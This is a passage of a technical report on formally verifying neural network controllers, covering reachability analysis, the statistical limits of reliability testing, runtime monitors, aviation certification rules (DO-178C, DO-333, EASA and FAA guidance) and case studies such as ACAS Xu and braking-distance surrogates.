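The main difficulty is that errors accumulate. Suppose the command is u = −0.5x and the next state is x + u. Each step halves x, so a system that starts between −1 and 1 is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. A verifier that bounds x and u separately ignores the fact that u depends on x. Its range for the state is −1.5 to 1.5 after one step and about −58 to 58 after ten, which is too wide to prove anything useful even though the system is stable.

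Better tools keep the link between state and command by expressing both as formulas in terms of the initial state, with an allowance for error. They also split the initial set into smaller pieces. Both measures slow the growth but don't stop it.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on twelve closed-loop benchmarks. The competition does not rank the tools. No controller has more than about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or twelve inputs. On an adaptive cruise control benchmark, each of the four tools needed at most four seconds of computing time to prove that a car keeps a safe distance when the car ahead slows down. The table shows harder cases for the three tools that attempted most of the benchmarks.

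| System and simulated time | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small robot, ordinary training, 6 s | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 135 s | Undecided |
| Small robot, robust training, 6 s | Proved in 2 s | Proved in 22 s | Proved in 8 s |
| Quadrotor drone, 5 s | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 3,466 s | Undecided |
| Pole balanced on a cart, 10 s | Proved for a smaller initial set | Undecided | No result |
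| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | Undecided | No result | Undecided |

The effect of error accumulation is clearest in the last two rows. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run has 500 rounds in which the enclosure can grow. CORA succeeded only after each of the four initial ranges was shrunk to 40% of its width, which leaves under 3% of the original set by volume. On the docking task, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosure "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this benchmark's difficulty to its safety rule, the only nonlinear one in the competition. JuliaReach could prove the rule for initial speeds up to half the intended limit.

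CROWN-Reach proved the drone property by splitting the initial set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove it only after shrinking six initial ranges to a hundredth of their width, which reduced the set to a trillionth of its volume. On the robot, CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the ordinary controller but only 25 for the robustly trained one.

The competition used the same twelve benchmarks in 2025. The tools' verdicts have hardly changed, though JuliaReach has become much faster on several of the benchmarks.

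The results also depend on how the tool models the control loop. In one benchmark, a pendulum must swing into a target range within half a second and stay there until the end of the first second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it does if the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models a controller that acts continuously, which makes the property false. A manufacturer who changed the timing of the control cycle would need a new proof.

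A verifier can also work backwards from the unsafe states to find which initial states might lead to them. This produces a map of safe starting points instead of a verdict on one set. For an avoid property, the verifier must overestimate the backward set so that it includes every state that might lead to danger. It must underestimate the set for a reach property, where only states that are certain to reach the goal can be included. Akinwande and colleagues report that their algorithm, which combines backward and forward analysis, improves greatly on earlier backward methods. These methods still become much slower as the number of state variables grows.

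### Guarantees without a time limit

A proof that a system is safe for the next 40 seconds does not cover an hour's drive. One way to remove the time limit is to find a set of safe states that the system can never leave. The VNN-COMP benchmark cersyve applies this approach to nine control tasks with two to six state variables. In each task, one network defines the set, and the verifier has to show that every state in the set is safe and that the controller always keeps the system inside it at the next step. If both hold, a system that starts in the set stays safe indefinitely.

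Daggitt and colleagues also connect a proof about a network to a proof about the system it controls, and the resulting safety guarantee has no time limit. They use a proof assistant to show that any controller with the verified property keeps the system safe, so engineers who retrain the network only have to rerun the verifier.

Their car in a crosswind shows how this works. At each step t, the network reads the current and previous sensor values, sₜ and sₜ₋₁, and returns a change in sideways velocity, uₜ. The verifier proves that whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

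|uₜ + 2sₜ − sₜ₋₁| < 1.25

The network has only two inputs, so the verifier can cover every pair of readings in this range. Writing pₜ for the car's distance from the centre of the road and gₜ for the next change in wind speed, the equations of motion give

pₜ₊₁ = 2pₜ − pₜ₋₁ + uₜ + gₜ

Each sensor reading equals the true position plus an error of at most 0.25, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step. When we substitute the network's property, the positions cancel and four terms remain. The network's deviation contributes less than 1.25, the wind at most 1, the current sensor error at most 0.5 because it counts twice, and the previous sensor error at most 0.25. These total less than 3, so the car is less than 3 units from the centre at the next step. The next reading is then below 3.25 in absolute value, so the property applies again, and the argument repeats for every later step.

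Daggitt and colleagues have also proved that a continuous-time model of a medical device stays safe indefinitely. As far as they know, theirs is the first such proof in a general-purpose proof assistant.

The proof for the car assumes that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. A manufacturer might justify this limit by calibrating the sensor, if it is a simple instrument. But if the position comes from a camera and a second network, proving the limit would require a formula for where the road is in any picture, and nobody can write that formula either.

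## Why are test results not enough for some functions?

When nobody can write down exactly what a network should do, engineers can still run the system, count its failures and estimate its failure rate. That is enough for many functions. But when one failure could kill everyone on a plane, the tolerable failure rate is so low that confirming it by testing would take impractically long.

### The rule of three

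Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. It passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can reject, at 95% confidence, any value of p that would give such a run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The rule also works for hours or miles if the failure rate is constant.

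The table applies it to four targets. The two road figures come from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which used the 2013 rates for American drivers.

| Target | Highest tolerable rate | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency shutdown system works when called on | 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| A driverless car injures people no more often than human drivers do | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
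| A driverless car kills people no more often than human drivers do | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| An aircraft function does not fail catastrophically | 1 per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day for 30 years would accumulate only 110 million hours. But the target is not absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that it leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in that fleet over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

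*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Even if 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the testing time needed. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as its programmers removed six bugs. They estimated that meeting the target would require removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Each fix may also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours from before the fix are weaker evidence that the fixed program is reliable. The problem is worse for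 a neural network, because retraining it to correct one error can change every weight.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion. If a tester starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failure, the tester should give it an even chance of surviving another t hours. A failure-free thousand-hour test therefore gives little evidence about the next million hours unless the tester already had good reason to trust the system.

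Simulation can supply far more hours. A thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would simulate 3 billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), reviewing their earlier work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but point out that doubts about the test equipment then matter more. For a network that reads camera images, the simulator would have to produce every dangerous combination of light, weather and traffic about as often as it occurs in reality. Testers would also need a way to judge billions of answers correctly.

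### What driverless fleets have changed

Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. That assumes the cars never kill anyone. If they do, the tester has to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. Showing that the cars' rate is 20% lower would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same 100 cars. This calculation assumes the human rate is known exactly and the cars' rate stays constant. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show, before the cars went on sale, that they were safe enough.

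Fleets are now much larger. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. By its count, those cars were in about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. In an independent study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million of the earlier miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

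Road testing can therefore establish more about injuries than it could in 2016, but deaths are harder to assess. At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance, which is just short of the 275 million miles needed, so even a record without deaths would not be quite enough. The cars also drove these miles with many software versions and in cities with little snow. Most importantly, they drove them after entering service. Waymo describes these figures as a check made after deployment, and uses other means to decide whether a new version is safe enough.

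Driving 271 million miles at 25 miles per hour takes about 11 million hours, less than half a per cent of the hours the aviation target would require.

### How engineers handled ordinary software

Conventional software has the same problem, and most safety standards respond by asking for a rigorous process instead of a measured failure rate. Higher assurance levels require more reviews, tests and independent checking. This is sensible, but it does not give a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all we know about a development method is that it met its target on ten products out of ten, the chance that it will do so on the next is 11/12. In 2011 they complained that there was still little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices help.

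Another remedy is redundancy, in which, for example, three teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But the failures are not independent, because some inputs are hard for every team. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Redundancy still helps, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, see clear evidence of some gain over a single version. However, measuring that gain at very low failure rates takes as much testing as measuring the reliability of the whole system.

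Networks can share failures too, as those in the ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues broke did.

Engineers also measure structural coverage, how much of a program the tests run. They may have to show that the tests ran every statement and took both branches of every decision. For the most critical functions, they sometimes prove a property of the program instead of running some of the tests that would have checked it.

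### Why code coverage says little about a network

The code that runs a neural network is mostly loops that multiply and add. Processing a single photograph can execute every line, even if the network was badly trained.

Measuring coverage by neurons instead of lines has the same problem. The two-neuron network with c = 0.45 fails for x between 0.45 and 0.55. Testing x = −1 turns both neurons off and testing x = 1 turns both on, so these two tests cover both states of each neuron. Testing x = 0.3 covers the only other possible combination, with the first neuron on and the second off. The outputs are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.15, so all three tests pass with complete coverage even though the network is unsafe.

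Coverage works better for ordinary code than for neural networks because a programmer usually writes a branch to handle a particular case, and a mistake in the branch often affects many of the inputs that reach it. Nobody designs the combinations of active neurons in a network, and the output can be right for one input and wrong for another that activates the same combination. Coverage also helps engineers find code that serves no requirement, but they can't trace the value of an individual weight to a requirement.

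### What a proof adds to the statistics

A verifier can find a failure however rare it is. If c is one billionth below 0.5, the two-neuron network fails on one input in a billion, and a random tester would need about 3 billion trials for a 95% chance of finding a failure. The proof by cases needs the same two cases as before. It shows that the lowest output is slightly negative and occurs at x = 0.5, which is therefore a counterexample.

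But a proof does not give a failure rate. Let S be the set of inputs that the proof covers. The network cannot violate the property inside S, so

P(failure) = P(input outside S) × P(failure, given an input outside S) ≤ P(input outside S)

If S contains every input that can physically occur, as it may for a controller with five measurements, the upper limit on the failure rate is zero, and the proof guarantees that property for every possible input. If S consists of small balls around test photographs, nearly every frame from a moving camera lies outside it, and the limit is close to 100%. For cases between these two, someone has to measure how often inputs fall outside S, and the rule of three applies to that measurement too.

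The formula assumes that inputs arrive by chance. An attacker who knows about a one-in-a-billion failure can cause it on the first attempt, so no number of random tests gives protection. A proof holds for whichever input in S the attacker chooses.

Even a proof that covers every input can be mistaken, because of a bug in the verifier or a difference between the model and the product. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that proof and good practice are evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that the software has no relevant fault. Someone who is 90% sure that a function is perfect can conclude that the chance of any failure over the fleet's whole life is at most 10%, which is about what the billion-hour target allows. But if the function has a fault, it may fail on many flights. The 90% would also rest largely on judgement, since Littlewood and Strigini found that nobody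 was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Competitions between neural network verifiers now provide a few such figures.

### When formal evidence matters most

The case for formal evidence therefore depends on how much harm a failure would do. If one failure in 10,000 uses is tolerable, 30,000 good tests are enough without a proof, but testing cannot supply the evidence when the limit is one failure in a billion uses.

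Whether test results are enough also depends on what else would catch an error. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours and a simpler backup misses one such error in 10,000. If the two fail independently, the system fails once in a billion hours, and engineers can test the network for 300,000 hours and the backup on 30,000 cases where it must act. Here too, the failures may not be independent, because glare that causes the network's error may also make the backup miss it. A human supervisor is a doubtful backup if the network rarely fails. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising a partly automated car can cause attention fatigue, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

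The presence of an adversary strengthens the case even when random failures would be tolerable.

Finally, proof requires a requirement that someone can write down formally. An aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs is well suited to proof because its errors could be catastrophic and its rules concern physical quantities. A pedestrian detector in a driverless car needs strong evidence at least as much, but its main requirement has no formula. Proofs of local robustness can support the safety argument for the detector, but most of the evidence has to come from testing and the design of the rest of the car.

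### Confining the network

Engineers can often avoid proving anything about the network by limiting what it can do. A runtime monitor is a small program that checks each command from the network and hands control to a simple backup if that command could lead to danger. The engineers then verify the monitor and the backup.

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at a distance d, and the backup can always brake at a rate b. The car can stop in time as long as

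d ≥ v²/(2b)

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the car can accelerate by at most 3 metres per second squared. Full acceleration between checks would move the car about 2 metres forward and raise its stopping distance to 41.2 metres. The monitor therefore lets the network drive if the gap is at least 43.3 metres and brakes otherwise. Whatever the network commands, the car will still have room to stop at the next check, where the same argument applies. The proof doesn't depend on the network's size or weights, so developers can retrain the network without redoing the proof.

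Littlewood and Strigini recommended this kind of separation in 1993, putting safety functions in simple subsystems and keeping monitors as independent as possible of the main controller. Johnson and Butler argue more broadly in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system with it in mind.

A monitor can also make a partial proof about a network more useful. If the monitor switches to the backup whenever an input lies outside the set S covered by the proof, such inputs are dangerous only when the monitor or the backup fails.

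For many functions this is a better use of effort than verifying a large network, but it has drawbacks. A cautious monitor will sometimes brake when the network was right, which annoys passengers and may cause a rear-end collision. The monitor also needs an accurate value of d. A radar might measure it well enough, but if the distance comes from a second neural network that reads camera images, neither the driving network nor its monitor will respond to a pedestrian that the second network misses. The backup must also be able to reach a safe state. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight needs a backup that can keep flying and land.

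## What evidence does aviation ask for, and what has been proved?

Aviation regulators ask how carefully the developer specified, built and checked the software, because no realistic test could show that it fails less than once in a billion flight hours. This approach works poorly for neural networks, and regulators are still deciding what to ask for instead. Researchers and manufacturers have proved properties of several aircraft networks, most of which take physical measurements as inputs.

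### How regulators approve airborne software

The usual route to approval is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. As Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as the definitive means of compliance for airborne software. The process runs roughly as follows:

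1. Engineers work out what could happen if the function failed, and assign the software a level from A to E.
2. The developer agrees a plan with the regulator.
3. The developer writes requirements, refines them until a programmer can code from them, and writes the code. Each piece of code must trace back to a requirement.
4. Reviewers check each stage against the one before, and testers run the compiled program on cases drawn from the requirements.
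5. The developer measures how much of the code those tests exercised and explains any gaps.

The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how thorough the tests must be.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement and decision, with each condition shown to matter on its own |
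| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, with a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

The code that runs a neural network can go through this process like any other program. That would show that the program correctly computes the function defined by the weights, but not that the function is safe.

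### Where proof may replace tests

A supplement called DO-333, published with DO-178C, lets developers use formal proof in place of some reviews and tests. It sets three main conditions:

- The developer writes the requirement, and the design or code it applies to, in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning.
- The method of analysis is sound, and the developer justifies this.
- The developer states and justifies every assumption.

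DO-333 doesn't require proof at any level. Proof also can't replace all testing, since some tests must still run on the target hardware to check assumptions about the compiler and the chip. Airbus replaced some unit tests of A380 software with proofs before DO-333 existed.

When developers replace tests with proof, they can no longer show that their checking was thorough by measuring how much code the tests exercised. Under DO-333, they must instead show, among other things, that the requirements are complete, meaning that they specify the right output for every possible input.

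The two-neuron network with c = 0.6 meets the three main conditions. The requirement that y be positive for every x from −1 to 1 has an exact meaning, the proof by cases is sound, and the lowest output of 0.1 is far larger than any rounding error. But the requirement is incomplete, because a network that always returned 5 would also satisfy it. Proof suits only the aircraft functions whose requirements are complete.

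### What EASA expects of a neural network

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems work with people as a team. The guidance is not law. It lists objectives a developer should meet and, for many of them, the means of compliance EASA anticipates.

The objectives follow a W-shaped process that EASA developed with the company Daedalean and describes in *CoDANN II* (2021). Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements going down one side and checks coming up the other. The W adds steps for managing the data, training the network and checking the trained network before engineers turn it into aircraft software.

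These are the objectives in Issue 02 that matter most for robustness:

| Objective | What the developer should do | Evidence EASA anticipates | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Limit how far errors in use can exceed errors in development | Statistical bounds | Not named |
| LM-12 | Verify the trained network's stability across the whole operational design domain (ODD) | Cases with sensor noise, including edge and corner cases | Not named |
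| LM-13 | Verify the trained network's robustness in adverse conditions | Tests with snow or fog, inputs from outside the ODD, and adversarial inputs | "Promising", but limited to local evaluations |
| IMP-06 | Verify that conversion for the aircraft has not harmed the network's properties | Specific verification methods | Named as an example of methods "expected to be necessary" |
| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | Verify the stability and robustness of the converted network | Similar cases to those for LM-12 and LM-13 | Not named |

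EASA's "stability" is close to local robustness because it concerns small fluctuations in the input, while its "robustness" means acceptable behaviour in adverse conditions. The paper therefore names formal methods under the objective that includes snow and fog, where they are weakest, but not under the one about sensor noise, where they are strongest. Even for sensor noise, LM-12 requires stability over the whole ODD, which a verifier can prove for a controller with five inputs but not for a network that takes photographs as input.

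For LM-13, EASA also suggests using mixed-integer programming to find adversarial inputs and adding them to the training data. Used this way, a verifier is a strong attack method and does not have to produce a proof.

IMP-06 comes closest to requiring formal evidence, but it mentions formal methods only as an example. The introduction to the same part of the paper also allows a developer to analyse the implementation or rerun the test data. Rerunning the test data would be a weak check against deliberately planted errors. EASA lists Winograd's method among the optimisations a developer may use, provided it does not change the network's behaviour beyond an agreed tolerance. Jia and Rinard's rounding attack succeeded most often against that method.

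LM-04 shows why purely statistical guarantees are also difficult. One bound that EASA quotes limits the gap between errors in development and errors in use to

√( (d·log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n )

where n is the number of training examples, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and d measures how flexible the family of networks is. If d is 10,000, a million examples and δ = 0.001 give a bound of 0.23, so a network with a 1% error rate in development could have a 24% error rate in use. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks without an unreasonable amount of data. It suggests that developers use bounds from a large separate test set in the meantime.

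Neither passage that recommends formal methods ties them to an assurance level. Issue 02 does adjust its objectives by level, requiring developers to meet some with independent checking and letting them treat others as optional. EASA will initially reject any aircraft application with a machine-learning component at level A or B, citing limited experience and the lack of means to meet some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. It also won't let a developer use the surrounding design to justify a lower level for such a component.

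EASA does not yet accept neural networks at levels A and B, where formal evidence would matter most, and this limit reduces the need for proof. On a large aeroplane, a major failure, the kind associated with level C, is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this rate takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which is expensive but possible.

### The draft European rules

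EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it responded to the EU AI Act by publishing a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

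EASA's summary of NPA 2025-07 does not mention formal methods. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone-training website, reports that the draft excludes systems that could fail catastrophically and systems that keep learning while in use. If the final rules keep the first exclusion, they will not yet cover the functions for which formal proof is most justified.

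EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. The announcement does not mention formal methods either.

In a September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) included robustness testing in the evidence it expects and suggested that regulators ask how an applicant verified a network's robustness. It did not mention proof, but its approach to tools would affect anyone who offers a proof. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the tool without that check, it should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This approach would favor a verifier whose proofs a second program can check.

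Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that there are no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives.

### The industry standard and the American approach

Manufacturers would prefer one standard that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic accept, as those regulators do with DO-178C. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering body SAE has been writing one, called ED-324/ARP6983. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a W-shaped process much like EASA's, and say the standard's first release is scheduled for mid-2026. That release covers only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

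Their account of the draft describes verification in general terms and includes no requirement for proof. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) presents formal verification in the context of the draft's work on robustness, so at least some people preparing to use the standard expect it to include a role for proof.

EASA worries that the standard will come too late to support its rules. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network instead of evaluating the finished product. That objection is a reason to use formal evidence, since a proof applies to the finished network, however it was trained.

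The FAA works case by case. In its 2024 roadmap, it tells applicants to use existing processes wherever they can, and to start with networks that perform less critical functions and do not change after training. Where existing methods don't fit, the applicant and the FAA agree on a method of compliance and record it in an issue paper.

Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft systems, took this route with a small network that replaces a slower conventional algorithm for recommending a cruising altitude to the pilot. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, the function is at level D. Collins described the network, its ODD and its training data, and supplied test results on accuracy and reliability. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can satisfy its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention a formal proof among that evidence.

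The FAA has also told industry that it wants evidence about characteristics of a trained network including its expected error, its behaviour inside and outside its ODD, and its sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when the input does. A verifier can prove a limit on sensitivity, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report no preference for proof over testing. Researchers at NASA (2024) do include formal methods in the evidence that could support certification of learned components.

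None of these documents makes a proof about a neural network compulsory:

| Document or approach | Position in late 2026 | Formal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | In use for airborne software | Accepted in place of some reviews and tests |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024 | Encouraged for robustness; an example of what EASA expects to be necessary for checking conversions |
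| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed, comments closed in March 2026 | Unmentioned in EASA's summary |
| Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed in August 2026 | Unmentioned in EASA's announcement |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | First release scheduled for mid-2026, levels C and D only | No requirement in Bezzecchi and colleagues' account |
| FAA | Case-by-case agreement | Open to negotiation, with no stated preference |

### Collision avoidance

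The best-known proofs about an aircraft function concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its original design looks up advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which is too large for some aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, and together the networks take up under 3 megabytes.

Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system gives the one with the lowest score. The system chooses one of the 45 networks according to its previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same altitude.

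Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks in 2017. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) credits Reluplex with proving the ten, but the results were more mixed, as these five show:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, undecided for 4 |
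| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | Counterexamples for 35 of 36 networks |
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| If the other aircraft is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | Proved for the one network checked, in about 50 hours |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample for the one network checked |

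The counterexamples are as useful as the proofs because they show engineers which situations to examine. Verifiers have also become much faster. Three now completely solve the ACAS Xu benchmark in VNN-COMP, which includes the proof that took Reluplex about 50 hours. The benchmark covers four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each.

Ten properties leave the right advice unspecified for most inputs, so they don't meet DO-333's condition on completeness. In 2021, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues proposed using the original table as the specification, because it gives the advice for every input. A verifier divides the input space into small boxes and tries to prove that the network's advice agrees with the table in each one. Wherever the proof fails, the aircraft keeps that part of the table and uses it instead of the network. If the failures are rare, the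 combined system is still much smaller than the original table.

Agreement with the table does not prove that two aircraft will never collide, because that depends on how both move after each piece of advice. Closed-loop verification is needed to analyze that movement.

### Networks that stand in for a calculation

The ACAS Xu networks are surrogates, meaning networks that imitate a slower or larger program. Surrogates are well suited to formal proof because the original program already specifies the right answer for every input.

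Airbus and its research partners have studied a neural network surrogate for a program that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. Overestimating the distance is a nuisance, but underestimating it could lead to the aircraft running off the end of the runway. The network must therefore never give a lower estimate than the original program.

Checking this at every speed sounds impossible, but the required distance always rises with speed. Write g(v) for the original program's answer at speed v and y(v) for the network's. Suppose that y also always rises with speed. Then for any v between 60 and 61 metres per second,

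y(v) ≥ y(60) and g(61) ≥ g(v)

so if y(60) ≥ g(61), the network's answer is high enough over the whole interval. One comparison covers infinitely many speeds. If the aircraft slows by 2 metres per second squared, g(v) = v²/4, which gives 900 metres at 60 metres per second and 930 metres at 61. The network's answer at 60 must then be at least 930, which is 30 metres too long. With intervals of 0.1 metres per second, the excess falls to 3 metres. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021) built a training method on this idea, and it extends to several inputs if the distance changes in a known direction with each.

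The argument depends on the network being monotonic, and an ordinary network may not be. Vidot, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) used mixed-integer programming to check this for the braking-distance network. Their method calculates lower and upper bounds on the share of the input space where monotonicity fails, and narrows the gap by splitting the space further. An engineer can then see how serious the problem is and where it occurs, not only that the property is false.

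Ducoffe adds local stability to the requirements for surrogates. In the example in her slides, each input may change by up to 5%, and every output must stay between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. The verifier calculates

max over all allowed inputs z, and all outputs i, of max( fᵢ(z) − uᵢ, lᵢ − fᵢ(z) )

The surrogate is stable if this number is zero or less. The formula works for networks with many outputs, such as one that predicts stress at many points on an aircraft part.

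In a talk hosted by MathWorks, Collins Aerospace presents a more general method for networks with a few inputs in known ranges. It divides the input space into regions, more finely in some places than others, and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each region. If every proof succeeds, the developer has a guaranteed limit on the error for all inputs. This guarantee would be far stronger than the statistical bounds EASA discusses under LM-04. Like other methods that split the input space, the method becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows.

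### Estimating when a part will wear out

ForMuLA, a joint project between EASA and Collins Aerospace, tested formal methods on a network with many more inputs. The network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use its estimates on the ground, so an error is less urgent than it would be in flight, though a missed fault could still matter. The project published its report in April 2023.

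The network is convolutional and reads a series of recent sensor measurements. The versions in VNN-COMP have 400 or 800 inputs and between about 60,000 and 262,000 parameters. Collins's engineers wrote down three kinds of requirement:

- Robustness requires the estimate to stay within a set tolerance when some measurements change slightly.
- Monotonicity requires the estimate not to rise when the measurements show more damage.
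- An if-then property requires the estimate to fall in a given range whenever certain measurements do.

Proving these properties for every possible series of measurements would have been too hard, so the engineers checked them around individual points in the test data and let only some of the measurements vary at a time. Like other local proofs, the results apply only near the points checked.

Cofer (2023) reports that the project verified properties including stability, robustness and monotonicity, and studied how well the tools scale. The summary in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for key objectives in EASA's concept paper. This goes further than Issue 02 of that paper, which mentions formal methods under robustness but not under stability. The summary also warns that the tools need further development before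 they can handle larger networks with more inputs.

### Networks that read camera images

Much of the demand is for a different kind of network, one that interprets images. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists uses such as spotting other aircraft, guiding a landing, inspecting parts and finding debris on a runway, and computer vision is the most common technique on the list. The worked examples in Issue 02 include a visual landing system from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing.

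In 2021, a team from Imperial College London and Boeing used Venus, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, to study two neural-network systems that Boeing had developed. Venus identified conditions under which the systems operate safely, and produced counterexamples where it could not guarantee safety. In 2023, members of the same groups analysed networks that an autonomous aircraft uses to estimate its position and orientation during landing. These studies show that verifiers can help engineers identify conditions under which a real aircraft system works, but identifying those conditions does not prove that the system is safe throughout its operational design domain (ODD).

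The most complete guarantee for a camera-based aircraft controller comes from a study of taxiing by Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2022). (Reluplex is the work of a different Katz.) An aircraft has to stay near the centre of a runway, using images from a camera that looks ahead. The researchers proceeded in three steps:

1. They trained a generator to produce the image that the camera would record for a given distance from the centre line and a given heading. Extra inputs account for other differences between images.
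2. They joined the generator to the controller, much as Wu and colleagues joined theirs to a classifier.
3. They enclosed all the positions the aircraft could reach over time.

The researchers proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and steers it towards the centre. But the images were only 8 by 16 pixels, far smaller than ordinary camera images. The proof covers only generated images, so the researchers also ran a separate statistical test of how well the generator reproduced a set of real ones.

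*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that exact methods are impractical beyond a few thousand neurons because verification is NP-complete. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, as Tjeng and colleagues' largest digit classifier showed. The paper's stronger objection is that exact verifiers need the network's weights, which a supplier may refuse to share.

A surrogate network is easier to certify than a runway detector because its requirements can be written down completely, not because of its size. A braking-distance network, for example, has a few inputs with known ranges, and an existing program defines the right answer. Nobody can write such a definition for a runway detector or a pedestrian detector, so even with a much faster verifier, the developer would lack the complete requirements that DO-333 expects.

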